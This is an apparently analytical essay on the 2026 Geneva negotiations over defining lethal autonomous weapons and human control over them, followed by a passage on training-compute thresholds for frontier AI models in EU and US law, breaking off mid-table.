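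In the earlier example of a drone that loses its link after an operator has picked a tank, the drone identifies and engages the target, but a person selected it. The 2024 wording therefore arguably covers the drone, while the later wording doesn't. A cruder munition that dives on the first hot object it detects selects and engages a target, but whether it "identifies" one depends on how strictly one reads that word.

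South Africa proposed changing "identify" to "positively identify" to make sure that weapons were reliable. Norway sympathised but pointed out that the amendment would exclude a machine that can't tell a tank from a tractor, because it was so bad at identifying targets. South Africa had made reliability, which autonomous weapons ought to have, part of the definition of an autonomous weapon.

Norway had wanted "identify" to remain an alternative to "select", and called accepting the cumulative list a big concession. It accepted the list because, under subparagraph A, a weapon still met the description when an operator had only set the parameters of its targets.

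Most familiar weapons are easy to classify under this wording. A munition that hunts for radars meets the definition, and so does a ship's automatic defence gun. A heat-seeking missile fired at a chosen aircraft does not, nor does software that ranks targets for an officer to approve. An anti-vehicle mine is doubtful, since a pressure fuse hardly identifies anything. Czechia warned against automatically covering air and missile defences, which have to react within seconds. Norway didn't mind covering such guns, because they raise no particular concern about human control and later rules could leave them unrestricted.

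### Lethal force

The group's mandate covers lethal autonomous weapon systems, but IHL does not define "lethal". Russia wanted the description to cover only systems that attack "causing death to a person". The United States, India and Israel preferred "with lethal force". Norway objected that if deaths defined the category, nobody could tell whether a weapon belonged to it until someone had fired it. Panama asked about a civilian who loses a limb but survives.

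The chair added "with lethal force" that afternoon, saying that some delegations would not accept the paragraph without it. At least ten other delegations then objected or expressed reservations, mostly because the phrase seemed to contradict subparagraph B. South Korea replied that there was no contradiction if the text described what a system *can* do. A system that can attack with lethal force still has that ability even when it is used only to destroy a truck. Switzerland suggested "with force" and Brazil "with physical force", and the United States was also open to dropping "lethal".

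The choice affects which devices the definition covers. Three examples that find and attack targets by themselves are a munition that destroys radars, a drone that catches other drones in a net, and a jammer that blocks radio signals. "With force" covers the munition and the drone. "With lethal force", read as a capability, covers only the munition, because its warhead can kill. Under Russia's original wording, the munition might count only when somebody died. China proposed covering only systems "designed primarily to cause death to persons", which would leave out all three.

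On 4 September, shortly before the group adopted the report, the chair read out the understandings that had guided the group's work. According to the United Nations transcript, the words "is capable of" also apply to the manner of engagement, and delegates should read the main sentence together with the subparagraph on effects. The radar-hunting munition therefore still fits the description even if it never kills anyone.

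### What a weapon can do and what it is for

India and Israel also wanted to replace "can" with "designed to". Israel argued that weapons law usually defines weapons by design, since design reflects intended use. India noted that the narrower phrase "primarily designed" in an older CCW protocol has caused disputes, and thought "designed to" would avoid them.

The chair disliked both versions and recalled the 88-millimetre anti-aircraft gun, which turned out to be a superb anti-tank weapon. Norway added that intent is hard to prove, and that makers design most weapons to produce a physical effect rather than specifically to kill people.

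Suppose a manufacturer sells a drone for use against targets that an operator has chosen, but its software also has a mode in which the drone chooses its own. If the definition says "designed to", the manufacturer could point to the manual and say that the drone isn't autonomous. The word "can" would cover the drone because it has the second mode. Governments that expect to inspect other people's weapons should prefer "can", because they can test a captured drone's capabilities.

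The word "can" is also ambiguous, though the Geneva debate hardly addressed this. A manufacturer might remove the drone's second mode but be able to restore it overnight with a software update. On a strict reading, the drone can't choose targets until it receives the update. A looser reading would count it as capable already, but would also cover almost any armed drone with a camera and a decent processor.

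The afternoon revision accidentally dropped the word "can", saying instead that the components "operate together to identify, select and engage" a target. Ireland observed that "to" might refer to design. India welcomed the new phrase because it avoided choosing between "can" and "designed to". But Russia, the United States, Britain and Pakistan asked for "can" to be restored, and the chair agreed. By 4 September the wording was "is capable of". The chair recorded that the group had considered but not adopted tests based on design purpose or primary function.

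### A munition sent against "tanks"

The hardest argument was about subparagraph A. Under its first sentence, a system still fits the description if people have only designed or programmed it, or have determined "a set of potential targets or characteristics thereof". The second sentence excludes a system if the personnel planning, deciding upon or carrying out the attack determine "the specific target or group of targets". Brazil understood the second sentence as a way to exclude fire-and-forget weapons, such as a missile that needs no further guidance after a pilot launches it at a chosen target.

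Suppose a commander launches a munition that can search 2,000 square kilometres for six hours and dive on a tank. The order is to attack any tank in the area. That looks like a set of characteristics, so the definition's first sentence covers the munition. But "the tanks in this area" also looks like a group of targets, in which case the second sentence excludes it.

Pakistan objected to this. Officers normally determine groups by their characteristics, so if the exclusion applies to groups picked out that way, it removes nearly everything the rule was supposed to keep. Weapons released over a wide area to choose their own victims from a broad category would escape the rule, though they were the reason governments set up the talks. The objection seems right, because two sentences that give opposite answers about the central case are worse than a fuzzy boundary.

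To fix this, the chair added a word, making the phrase "specific group of targets". The ICRC wanted "group of specific targets", because a "specific group" might still mean tanks in general. The chair answered that if every target in the group had to be specific, the words "group of" would add nothing. Mexico was happy to delete them and refer only to "the specific target or targets". The difference was subtle enough to confuse people in the room. Brazil said Russia supported the ICRC's word order, but the transcript shows Russia rejecting it.

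The chair kept "specific group of targets" and explained for the record on 4 September that it means a group that personnel have themselves determined, such as a particular formation they have identified. If personnel specify only a category or class, and the system determines which objects within it to attack, the system still meets the definition. The Pentagon drew much the same distinction in 2023 between a particular flotilla and a model of tank.

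Brazil had a separate worry about time. Its amendment would exclude a system only if the personnel also determined "the time and circumstances of the engagement". When a missile arrives within minutes, the situation is roughly what its operator expected, but it may have changed if a munition circles for hours or days, even if someone chose the target individually. In the example, the commander might order an attack on eleven tanks that a reconnaissance drone filmed at nine o'clock. By three in the afternoon, the tanks could be parked beside a hospital, or their crews could have surrendered.

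| Order | "Specific group of targets", unexplained | "Group of specific targets" | With the chair's explanation | With Brazil's amendment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any tank in the area, for six hours | Unclear | Inside | Inside | Inside |
| Eleven tanks filmed at 9.00, attacked within ten minutes | Outside | Outside | Outside | Outside |
| The same eleven tanks, attacked at any time in six hours | Outside | Outside | Outside | Inside |

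The last column assumes that the commander could foresee the circumstances of the ten-minute attack, and that nobody fixed the circumstances of the six-hour attack. The chair's explanation answers Pakistan's objection to the first order but does not address the third. It also leaves some borderline cases. For example, a commander who orders an attack on the tanks of a named brigade, wherever they now are, has identified a formation without knowing where any of its tanks is or what is next to it.

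Delegates tried four versions of Brazil's idea in one afternoon. The chair shortened it to "the moment of engagement". Britain replied that nobody determines the exact moment at which a mine, a loitering munition or even a guided missile meets its target, so the phrase would cover weapons that armed forces already use. It proposed "circumstances of engagement" instead. South Korea doubted that anyone could determine those precisely on a battlefield and wanted to add "anticipated" or "general". India asked what the phrase meant and where it came from. The United States offered "the timing of the attack". Singapore and India thought that limits on time belonged in the rules on use, which already dealt with duration and area. The understandings that the chair recorded on 4 September don't mention time or circumstances.

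Leaving the question of time to those later rules works only for weapons they cover. If the description excludes the six-hour attack on the eleven tanks, a limit on how long autonomous weapons may operate won't apply to it. IHL would still apply, as France pointed out, because falling outside the description doesn't exempt a weapon from existing law.

### How the group reached agreement

Governments that had disagreed for a decade accepted the paragraph partly because it had so little legal effect. Pakistan said the characterization didn't need to be watertight because it prohibited nothing, permitted nothing and imposed no obligation. According to the United Nations transcript of 3 September, France and Portugal reminded their colleagues that the group was not negotiating a treaty. The rest of the text contains prohibitions, but it is a non-binding list of elements for a possible instrument.

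The chair protected that feature when delegations disagreed over a paragraph in the December text, under which states "shall" refrain from making or acquiring autonomous weapons that nobody can use lawfully. Some delegations refused "shall" because it sounded like a treaty, but "should" would have risked weakening existing duties. On 3 September the chair deleted the paragraph and left the matter to future negotiations. Austria, Belgium and Brazil regretted this.

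Subparagraph C also helped by making the description "without prejudice" to later understandings. A government that found it too broad could hope to exclude some weapons later, and one that found it too narrow could hope to add some. Norway wanted to err on the broad side because it thought narrowing a definition would be easier than widening it. It still accepted the text, although it expected some worrying systems to fall outside it.

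Norway also said that the relation between the two sentences of subparagraph A wasn't entirely clear, and called this constructive ambiguity, the diplomatic term for wording deliberately left unclear so that each side can accept it. The method resembles the abstract agreements that Sunstein describes among legislators. A few days later the chair removed much of the ambiguity by reading out what "specific group of targets" meant, and nobody objected. But the explanation is only in the record, so a government that dislikes it can disown it more easily than if it were in the text.

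The chair also kept the most contested idea, meaningful human control, out of the paragraph. Cuba wanted the description to cover any system without such control throughout its life. Coverage would then have depended on a phrase whose meaning governments dispute even more than that of "autonomous". The chair told delegates that paragraph 25 described weapons and that human control came later.

Turkey's consent shows how limited an agreement can be. Turkey was the only delegation to speak when the chair invited comments after reading out the understandings. It said it would not discuss paragraph 25, but recorded that it regarded the paragraph as purely descriptive. It would join the consensus on the understanding that the text created no new legal obligations and that each "must" restated duties a state already had. Turkey isn't a party to Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty on the conduct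 of war, and didn't want to acquire that treaty's obligations through a report. It added that the group's work should not become a step towards a binding instrument. The chair then "stopped the clock", a diplomatic fiction that lets a meeting run past its deadline, and the group adopted the report that night.

### The November conference

The group recommended that the parties to the convention endorse the text and decide by consensus how the work should continue. Within days governments were disagreeing about how to continue. At a preparatory meeting in September, recorded in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, Russia said that the group should remain a forum for discussion. Austria answered that more discussion would settle nothing and asked for a mandate to negotiate. It also complained that a few delegations had forced fundamental changes to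 the text at the last minute.

On 23 October the Peruvian ambassador Elmer Schialer, who was to chair the relevant committee, proposed starting negotiations and completing a draft protocol by 2028, with 15 days of talks each year. Seven countries had already proposed a faster schedule of 25 days of negotiation and a draft in 2027, according to Løvold (2026) in *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*. Bot Mutiny's *UN Talks on Autonomous Weapons Treaty Collapse in Geneva After Russian Objections* (2026), which relays the Guardian's reporting, names the seven as Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama. By halfway through the conference, Stop Killer Robots had counted 98 states in favour of a legally binding instrument (*98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*).

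Under the consensus rule, that support wasn't enough. The talks ended just before five in the morning on Saturday 21 November, after an all-night session. The conference told the group "to elaborate by consensus" an instrument that, according to the Guardian, "may not carry any legal obligations". The Guardian attributes the collapse to Russian objections, while JURIST blames the United States as well. The New Indian Express's *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (2026) describes the same result more positively.

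"Elaborate" is also deliberately ambiguous. Austria can read elaborating an instrument as drafting a treaty, while Russia can read it as more discussion. But the delegates all understood how "elaborate" differed from "negotiate", so they stayed up all night debating which to use.

The agreed description didn't prevent this fight, and nothing suggests that the description caused it. The wording may change within the next two years. If the group moves towards binding rules, governments will have more reason to care about each phrase in paragraph 25, and subparagraph C lets them reopen every one.

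### Which disputes were about meaning

The dispute over "functionally integrated" was mostly about meaning. Brazil wants a binding treaty and Russia and the United States oppose one, yet all three accepted a plainer phrase within an afternoon. The dispute over word order in "specific group of targets" was also largely about meaning. Once the chair had explained that the phrase covers a formation but not a category, the two main versions led to the same results in the tank example.

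The argument about time was partly about which weapons to cover and partly about what the words meant. Pakistan and Turkey both read "and the moment of engagement" as a second condition, so that a loitering munition would stay inside the description unless people had determined both its target and the moment it struck. Pakistan called this the most important improvement in the text, and Turkey opposed it for the same reason. Because they agreed on what the words did, better drafting could not settle their dispute. Turkey's request that nothing in the report affect industrial activities suggests an interest in the outcome, though it doesn't prove one. Nigeria feared that the phrase would widen the exclusion, the opposite of how Pakistan and Turkey read it.

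The dispute over "lethal" was also partly about wording and partly about the purpose of the law. The wording question was whether "lethal" referred to a weapon's capability or to its results, and the phrase "is capable of" resolved it. The disagreement about purpose remained. China wanted to regulate weapons for killing people, while Switzerland wanted to cover machines that choose their own targets, whether people or objects. Both views are coherent, and a government could hold either without owning any drones.

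The dispute over "designed to" is harder to classify. India said the phrase was not a red line, which sounds like a preference about drafting. Israel cited established practice in weapons law, which is a respectable reason, but a design test would also favour any government that makes advanced weapons and wants to describe their purpose itself. China pressed for the narrowest version and didn't get it, but still welcomed the report's adoption. It might have held out longer if the paragraph had triggered a ban.

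In September Russia told the preparatory meeting that existing law was sufficient, that it saw no convincing case for new restrictions and that autonomous weapons had big advantages. The first two points could reflect a sincere view of the law, while the third is closer to a statement of Russia's interests. Rewording paragraph 25 would not have answered any of these points.

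## Human judgement and control

A broad definition of an autonomous weapon covers both a ship's automatic defence gun and a machine that tracks down and attacks people in a city. Most governments want to keep the gun and many want to ban the machine, so a law with this definition needs a second test to separate them. In the Geneva talks, that test is whether people exercise enough judgement and control over the weapon or its effects.

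A narrow definition doesn't need the second test. A weapon with all five characteristics that China listed in 2018 acts without human intervention and can't be stopped, so there is no human control to assess. The description that the GGE adopted in September 2026 is much broader, because it depends on what a system is capable of doing. EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) argues that, on a literal reading, even parts of a sensor network could fall within it because they are capable of contributing to an attack. A government that owns such a network can't easily deny that it belongs to an autonomous weapon, so to protect the network it has to argue about what the rules for autonomous weapons require.

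### From "meaningful" to "context-appropriate"

The campaign group Article 36 brought the phrase "meaningful human control" into the debate in 2013, when it asked the British government to commit to such control over individual attacks. The word "meaningful" rules out token involvement, such as pressing a button whenever a light comes on with no idea what the weapon is about to hit.

The Pentagon had chosen a different phrase a few months earlier. Under its directive, the design of an autonomous weapon must leave room for "appropriate levels of human judgment" by the people who command and operate it. A person can finish judging before the launch, whereas control suggests they can still affect what happens after it. An officer who studies an area carefully and then releases a munition that nobody can call back has exercised judgement, but has little control from then on.

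The GGE combined human judgement and human control. Its November 2024 draft would have prohibited weapons that operate without context-appropriate human control and judgement, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. The GGE on LAWS draft of December 2025 no longer contained that prohibition. It described "context-appropriate human judgement and control" as "needed" for compliance with international law, and listed measures by which states "should" ensure it. Acheson (2026) reports in *GGE Informal Consultations Show Cautious Optimism and Remaining Concerns* that the chair had also moved the phrase from the section on existing law to the one on obligations specific to autonomous weapons.

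Campaigners kept using the older phrase, "meaningful human control". Stop Killer Robots' *Statement on Box V* (2026) argued that meaningful accountability is possible only with meaningful human control. Belgium reminded the group that "human judgment and control" was already a compromise for governments that had wanted "meaningful". UNODA's programme of side events for the final session included one on "the Retreat from 'Meaningful'". The United States, by contrast, rejected the term "human control" in March 2026 and proposed "good faith human judgement and care", according to the Lieber Institute's *Human Responsibility Retained* (2026).

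### Whose control

In the final session, the chair reordered the phrase as "control and human judgment". "Human" naturally describes both nouns in the original order but only judgement in the new one, so something other than a person might exercise the control.

Israel welcomed the change because, according to the United Nations transcript, it thought the old word order encouraged readers to infer a duty of continuous human control. Britain also supported the change, arguing that human mechanisms are only one part of the controls an armed force uses. Pakistan objected that only people set a weapon's search area or time limit, and that the new wording suggested "a machine could control itself". Human Rights Watch (2026) wanted "human" to modify both nouns.

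Finland has noted that every weapon has a point of no return, after which the operator can't call off the attack, but that an autonomous weapon's own software might still abort it. Suppose a munition out of radio contact recognises a school bus and turns away. On Britain's view, that safeguard can count as part of the control. On Pakistan's view, the people who designed the safeguard and decided to rely on it exercised the control, and they remain answerable for it. Both countries would probably want the munition to have the safeguard, but they would disagree about a government that relied on it instead of keeping a radio link.

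A second dispute concerned timing. *Report on the virtual informal consultation of the GGE on LAWS* (Varella, 2025) shows that the chair had been asking since 2025 whether control must be direct or can come before activation. The chair's text for the final session allowed people to exercise control "directly or indirectly, provided they determine" that the use of the weapon will comply with the law. Pakistan pointed out that "provided" could turn the determination into a substitute for control. A commander who concluded in good faith that an attack would be lawful would satisfy the paragraph, even if people could do little to restrain the weapon. Norway added that commanders have a duty of constant care under Additional Protocol I, so they may have to reassess an attack when circumstances change.

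Ireland proposed that people must also remain able to act on their judgement for as long as the weapon is operating. Singapore replied that this seemed to require constant control, which contradicts the idea of autonomy and is impossible when a missile is seconds away. Norway read the proposal more narrowly, to mean that whenever the law requires a judgement, someone must be able to act on it at that moment.

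Pakistan thought it was closer to the United States than either had supposed, since both wanted people to "give effect" to their judgements. It identified the remaining difference as one between care and capacity. Care is a standard of conduct, while capacity is an ability to act. A commander who takes care but cannot stop the weapon meets the first requirement and fails the second, so choosing a different adjective will not reconcile the two.

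The report the group adopted kept the reversed order. When the chair presented it to the preparatory meeting for the November conference, he described a requirement for control and human judgement to ensure compliance with "international law applicable in armed conflict", wording the United States had suggested.

### Tracking and tracing

Philosophers had already tried to turn "meaningful human control", the phrase the diplomats were arguing about, into a theory. The best-known attempt, *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* by Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven (2018), sets two conditions. The tracking condition requires the whole system, including its operators and procedures, to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and use it and to the relevant facts of its environment. The tracing condition requires at least one person in the chain of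 design and use to understand what the system can do and that others may rightly hold them responsible for its effects.

Suppose a commander wants to destroy enemy radars so that aircraft can cross a valley safely, and sends a munition that recognises radars by their signals.

1. Before the launch, the commander has a reason to attack radars and a reason to spare civilians. Intelligence shows three radars, all in open country, so the two reasons don't conflict.
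2. Forty minutes after the launch, the enemy parks a fourth radar beside a hospital and switches it on.
3. The munition detects the signal and matches it to its list. So far it is responding to the commander's reason for attacking.
4. The munition has no means of detecting a hospital. If nobody else notices and stops it, nothing in the system responds to the reason for sparing civilians, and tracking fails.
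5. The munition dives and patients die. If the commander had learned in training that it couldn't recognise hospitals, tracing succeeds. If the manual promised that it could, and the engineers believed this too, nobody understood the weapon well enough and tracing fails.

The commander could have prevented the failure in step 4 by programming a forbidden zone around the hospital before launch. The munition would then have responded to the right reason without anyone watching a screen. But an officer who approved each target in five seconds, from a display that showed only radar signals, would not have saved the hospital. On this theory, then, a person's approval of every attack is neither necessary nor sufficient for meaningful control.

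Either condition can also be met without the other. If training is good but there is no forbidden zone, the commander is answerable for an attack that the system failed to control. A forbidden zone protects the hospital even if the manual is misleading, but then there may be nobody to hold responsible if something else goes wrong.

The theory works well as a checklist for designers and investigators, but a treaty would need more precision. Which reasons are "relevant" is open to dispute, and a system can be more or less responsive to them. If one munition avoids hospitals in 80 of 100 tests and another in 97, the second tracks reasons better, but the theory doesn't specify what score is good enough.

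### Three objections

Critics usually cite Singapore's air-defence example as evidence that requiring human control is too strict for weapons that armed forces already have. The example counts against a duty to intervene at any moment, which even someone firing a rifle would violate. Few delegations wanted that duty, although Sri Lanka called the word "indirect" a loophole and asked for real-time control. Under the ICRC's more moderate version, people must control a weapon's effects in the circumstances of a specific attack but needn't directly control the weapon itself. A warship's defence gun can meet that requirement in open water because the crew knows roughly what the gun will fire at and has cleared the area, even if the crew can't react to each missile.

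Other delegations feared that the phrase would require too little. Nigeria warned against "nominal or ineffective" involvement, and Sri Lanka expected armed forces to cite "operational context" whenever they wanted less control. Context-appropriate control is a standard, like "reasonable speed", so somebody must decide what it requires in each case, and in war the first to decide is usually the commander who wants to attack. Ukraine said that leaving "control" and "judgment" undefined can be a deliberate strategy, but urged the group to adopt that strategy "with our eyes open".

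The last objection is that IHL already covers the matter. Commanders must distinguish soldiers from civilians, avoid disproportionate harm and take precautions, whatever weapon they use. Israel called existing law sufficient, and Australia described control and human judgement as a means of complying with it rather than a separate duty. Denmark, taking a middle position, accepted that IHL contains no explicit rule on human control, but thought that using an autonomous weapon in compliance with IHL required some human involvement.

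Redundancy can be a reason to resist a phrase in a legal text. Lawyers tend to assume that every phrase has some effect, so a redundant one may later acquire a meaning that its drafters didn't intend. Norway acknowledged that some delegations thought the disputed phrase had "the hallmark of a new legal standard".

The two views differ over a hypothetical machine that distinguishes soldiers from civilians and weighs civilian harm more accurately than any officer, with no human judgement during or shortly before its attacks. People who see control only as a means of complying with the law have little reason to object to this machine, while those who think humans should make decisions about killing, however accurate machines become, would still object. Sri Lanka avoided choosing between these views by maintaining that machines "simply cannot perform" the reasoning that IHL requires, but that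 is a prediction about technology and could turn out to be wrong. The adopted text calls for control and human judgement to ensure compliance, which favours the first view. Governments that hold the second view accepted the text, but they have a reason to reopen it.

### Turning the phrase into measures

The December 2025 draft listed measures that make the phrase easier to apply. States should limit a weapon's autonomous engagements by type of target, duration, area and number. They should also ensure that the weapon can't significantly change its mission parameters without human intervention, and that either people can deactivate it in time or it deactivates or destroys itself. The draft that the group took into its final session also required weapons to be predictable and reliable, according to the ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026).

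None of these measures contains a number, although some could. The ICRC pointed out in the debate that they set no maximum area or time.

| Measure | Possible precise limit | What would still need judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Types of target | A closed list, such as tanks and warships | Whether this object is one, and whether its crew has surrendered |
| Duration | Hours | How quickly the situation may change |
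| Area | Square kilometres | How many civilians are inside it |
| Number of engagements | Attacks before a person must authorise more | How much harm one attack may do |
| Changed mission parameters | A list of settings that only a person may change | Whether the person knows enough to approve the change |
| Deactivation | Seconds from command to shutdown | Whether to give the command |
| Predictability | A maximum error rate in tests | Whether the tests resemble the battlefield |

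A single worldwide limit on area or duration would work badly. Suppose an aircraft with 12 missiles searches for tanks and mistakes one civilian vehicle in 1,000 for a tank. Over 100 square kilometres of desert it might inspect 20 civilian vehicles and make an average of 0.02 mistaken attacks. Over the same area of suburbs it might inspect 5,000 and make an average of 5. The same area limit would therefore allow 250 times as many mistaken attacks in the suburbs. A limit small enough to protect civilians there would make the aircraft useless in the desert.

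Limiting the number of engagements is different, because it limits the damage wherever the aircraft flies. If a person has to authorise each attack after the first, the aircraft can make at most one mistake before somebody has a chance to notice. The chair nevertheless dropped the number of engagements from his suggestions for the final session. Denmark welcomed the change, while Norway, Nigeria and the ICRC asked him to reverse it. Norway accepted that "scale of operation" already covered the number of engagements, but thought that commanders needed the more concrete guidance. An operation can cover a small area for a short time and still include a dozen attacks, which supports Norway's view.

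The measure on mission parameters went through three vague qualifiers. In December 2025 it barred a weapon from "significantly" modifying its parameters without human intervention, and by the final session the word was "substantially". On 3 September 2026 the chair replaced it with "material", saying that "substantially" had "a certain level of unhelpful ambiguity", according to the United Nations transcript. But whether a change is material is also a matter of degree. The new word makes it no clearer whether a munition could extend its search by 200 metres to follow a tank without human intervention. A list would be clearer. It might let a weapon change its route and height but require approval for changes to its target types, area or time limit.

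Belgium found a different gap. The text required a human to approve a change but didn't specify which one, so an employee of the manufacturer could do it from an office. Belgium wanted to close this gap by specifying "a human operating the system". Israel's amendment would have removed the human from the measure altogether and forbidden only modifications that violate IHL, because lawful software updates can occur without anyone's involvement at the time.

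The United States objected to the phrase "in a timely manner" in the text on deactivation because IHL sets no abstract time limits on a weapon's operation. It suggested borrowing from the CCW's rules on mines, so that forces would deactivate a weapon, where feasible, once it no longer served its military purpose. That rule would cover an abandoned munition but not one about to hit a bus, so the United States also proposed a separate measure on redirecting, suspending or cancelling an attack where feasible.

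The delegations also disagreed about whether states had to take all these measures. The ICRC considered all of them necessary, even if the details vary from case to case. Israel wanted a list of things that measures "can include, where appropriate". The United States thought three were always necessary: a responsible chain of command, an assessment of the expected effects, and steps to limit harm to civilians. It was stricter than the ICRC on one point. The draft required only that those responsible "can" limit a weapon's effects, and the United States objected that they must actually do so, as the law requires.

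Norway praised the chair's introductory sentence for describing the measures as neither mandatory nor optional. Pakistan, which wanted them mandatory, accepted this as better than a list from which states could choose. This ambiguity is more serious than the one about "material" because it affects every measure on the list. A precise two-hour limit would achieve little if a government could decide that it didn't apply.

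### Who decides what is enough

The positions of the ICRC, Britain, Russia and Turkey differ most over who decides whether control is adequate.

The ICRC wants common rules to settle as much as possible in advance. Besides the measures, it wants states to adopt the two rules it recommended in August 2026, which would ban autonomous weapons that target people and limit others to striking objects that are military by nature. The second rule matters because a civilian bus might carry soldiers for a while and return to civilian use before the weapon strikes. The ICRC also finds it hard to imagine realistic combat in which autonomous weapons could target people without a significant risk of unlawful attacks, including on soldiers who are wounded or surrendering. If states adopted both rules, commanders would face fewer difficult judgements because the law would already rule out situations that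 require them.

Britain leaves more to the people who plan an attack. Additional Protocol I already requires a judgement about expected harm and military advantage. Britain starts from that judgement and treats measures of control as ways of putting it into effect. The measures can apply to the weapon, its environment or the organisation that uses it, at any stage from design onwards. This approach fits the way armed forces work and, like the tracking condition, considers the whole system. But it makes tracing harder, because each of the many people involved might have controlled only a small part of the outcome.

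Russia told the preparatory meeting in September that human control over the functioning of these weapons was an important element in ensuring compliance with IHL. It added that states should decide the "specific forms and methods of such control" for themselves, according to the United Nations transcript. The United States rejects the phrase "human control" but proposed detailed measures that it considers always necessary. Counting the governments that support human control would therefore put Russia closer to the ICRC than the United States is, although the American proposals would constrain a commander more than Russia's.

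Turkey joined the consensus but said that the references to control and human judgement create no standard beyond existing IHL and don't require constant direct control, according to the United Nations transcript. It also understood the measure on mission parameters as still allowing a weapon to act by itself within limits that a person has authorised, including for navigation and self-protection. Most supporters of the text could accept that reading of the measure, and several had said much the same about constant control. Turkey's view that the text adds no new standard differs from the position of the ICRC, which wants restrictions that go beyond existing law.

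Suppose each of the four had to assess a radar-hunting munition that a commander launched for 12 hours and could not recall. The ICRC would probably object that it could not be deactivated. Britain would ask what effects the commander could foresee and what had been done in advance to limit them. Turkey would ask whether the attack complied with the state's treaty obligations. Russia would let the government that launched the munition decide whether its control was adequate. Other governments could still object to whom the munition killed, but they would have no agreed standard for objecting that nobody could stop it.

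## Training compute as the test for a frontier model

Lawmakers have set a numerical test for frontier AI models based on the total number of arithmetic operations used to train them, while diplomats in Geneva have set no such test for adequate human control over weapons. Even with a precise threshold such as 10^26 operations, developers and regulators may disagree about a model's total because the laws leave some doubt about which operations to count.

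### Two ways to count

A floating-point operation, or FLOP, is one addition or multiplication of two numbers in the format that computers use for decimals. Training a model takes little else. Developers split the training text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and have the model predict each token from the ones before it. A prediction takes about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. Working out how to adjust the parameters afterwards takes about four more. This gives a simple formula:

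operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B, which has 405 billion parameters, on about 15.6 trillion tokens. Multiplying 6 by 4.05 × 10^11 and 1.56 × 10^13 gives about 3.8 × 10^25 operations. This is well above the European threshold of 10^25 and well below the American one of 10^26.

A developer can also start from the hardware:

operations = chips × seconds × peak speed per chip × utilisation

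Utilisation is the share of its peak speed that a chip achieves in practice. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's research centre, reports that it is usually between 20% and 60% for language models. Meta used 16,384 Nvidia H100 chips, each with a peak of about 989 trillion operations per second. If utilisation was 40%, the cluster passed the European threshold on the 18th day and reached the model's total after about 68 days. It would have needed about 179 days to reach the American threshold.

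For a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only a few of its many subnetworks, the first formula should count only the parameters active for each token, because the others add no operations. Erben and colleagues recommend this method. DeepSeek-V3, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, has 671 billion parameters but uses about 37 billion for any one token. DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens, so counting the active parameters gives about 3.3 × 10^24 operations, a third of the European threshold. Counting all the parameters would give 6 × 10^25, six times the threshold.

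The two methods often disagree. In a comparison of 23 estimates that Erben and colleagues cite, they differed by a factor of 1.4 on average. If one method gives 8 × 10^24 and the other 1.12 × 10^25, only the second puts the model above the European threshold. Erben and colleagues would require developers to report both estimates and use the geometric mean, which in this example is 9.5 × 10^24. A regulator might also take a large gap between the two as a sign that the developer had left something out.

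The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) let a provider choose either method and accept an estimate that is accurate to within 30%. With that margin, if the estimate is between about 7.7 × 10^24 and 1.43 × 10^25, the true total could be on either side of the threshold. Providers must still report the number to two significant figures. The margin appears only in the guidelines, which aren't binding. Under the AI Act, a model whose provider honestly estimated its compute at 9.5 × 10^24 is above the threshold if the true total is 1.1 × 10^25. California's SB 53 contains neither a formula nor a margin of error.

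These doubts matter only for models close to a threshold. A factor of 1.4 would not change how Llama 3.1 405B or DeepSeek-V3 is classified.

### The thresholds in law

| Law | Threshold (operations) | Effect of exceeding it |
|---|---|---|
| EU guidelines | 10^23, for models that generate language, or images or video from text | Normally counts as a general-purpose model |
| EU AI Act, Article 51 | 10^25 | Presumed to have high impact capabilities |
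| California, SB 53 | 10^26 | Frontier model |
| New York, RAISE Act | 10^26, with a link to New York | Frontier model |
| Illinois, SB 315 | 10^26 | Frontier model |
| US Treasury rule on investment in Chinese AI | 10^23 | Investor must notify the Treasury of certain deals |
| Same rule | 10^25, or 10^24 for models trained mainly on biological sequences | Certain deals prohibited |

The Commission chose a threshold of 10^23 operations by looking at models with about a billion parameters, because the Act's preamble suggests that a model of that size, trained on a lot of data, should count as general. The threshold corresponds only loosely to model size. Of the eight models the Commission examined, one with 3.8 billion parameters falls below it, at 7.5 × 10^22 operations, while another with only 600 million exceeds it, at 1.3 × 10^23. The Commission's draft had proposed 10^22, according to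 Bird & Bird's *Taking the EU AI Act to Practice*. In a footnote to the final guidelines, the Commission explained the increase by noting that several of the smaller models behind the draft came from academic groups and non-profits that had trained them only for research.

The guidelines give the example of a model trained with 10^24 operations, which exceeds the threshold but doesn't qualify because it only transcribes speech well.

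New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, and it takes effect in January 2027. According to Gluck's *Comparison of California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act*, the amended version, unlike California's law, covers only models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in New York. It also exempts universities' academic research. The American figure goes back to a 2023 executive order, which President Trump revoked in January 2025. Rosenthal-Larrea and Finn's *Beyond FLOPs* reports that the order used 10^26 for models in general and 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequence data, and that both numbers were supposed to be temporary.

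### What goes into the total

A hypothetical model shows how much measured training compute depends on the counting rules. It has 100 billion parameters, and its developer first trained it on 10 trillion tokens of text, a stage called pre-training. The developer then used reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems and learns from the successful attempts. The model generated 20 trillion tokens of attempts, and the developer trained it on the best 2 trillion. Generating a token takes only the two operations per parameter needed for a prediction.

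| Work | Operations (× 10^24) | Counts under the EU guidelines? | Counts under SB 53? |
|---|---|---|---|
| An earlier run that the developer abandoned | 3.0 | No | Probably not |
| Generating private text to train on | 1.5 | Yes | Unclear |
| Pre-training | 6.0 | Yes | Yes |
| Writing attempts | 4.0 | Yes | Probably |
| Learning from the best attempts | 1.2 | Yes | Yes |
| Training a second model to grade the attempts | 0.5 | No | Unclear |

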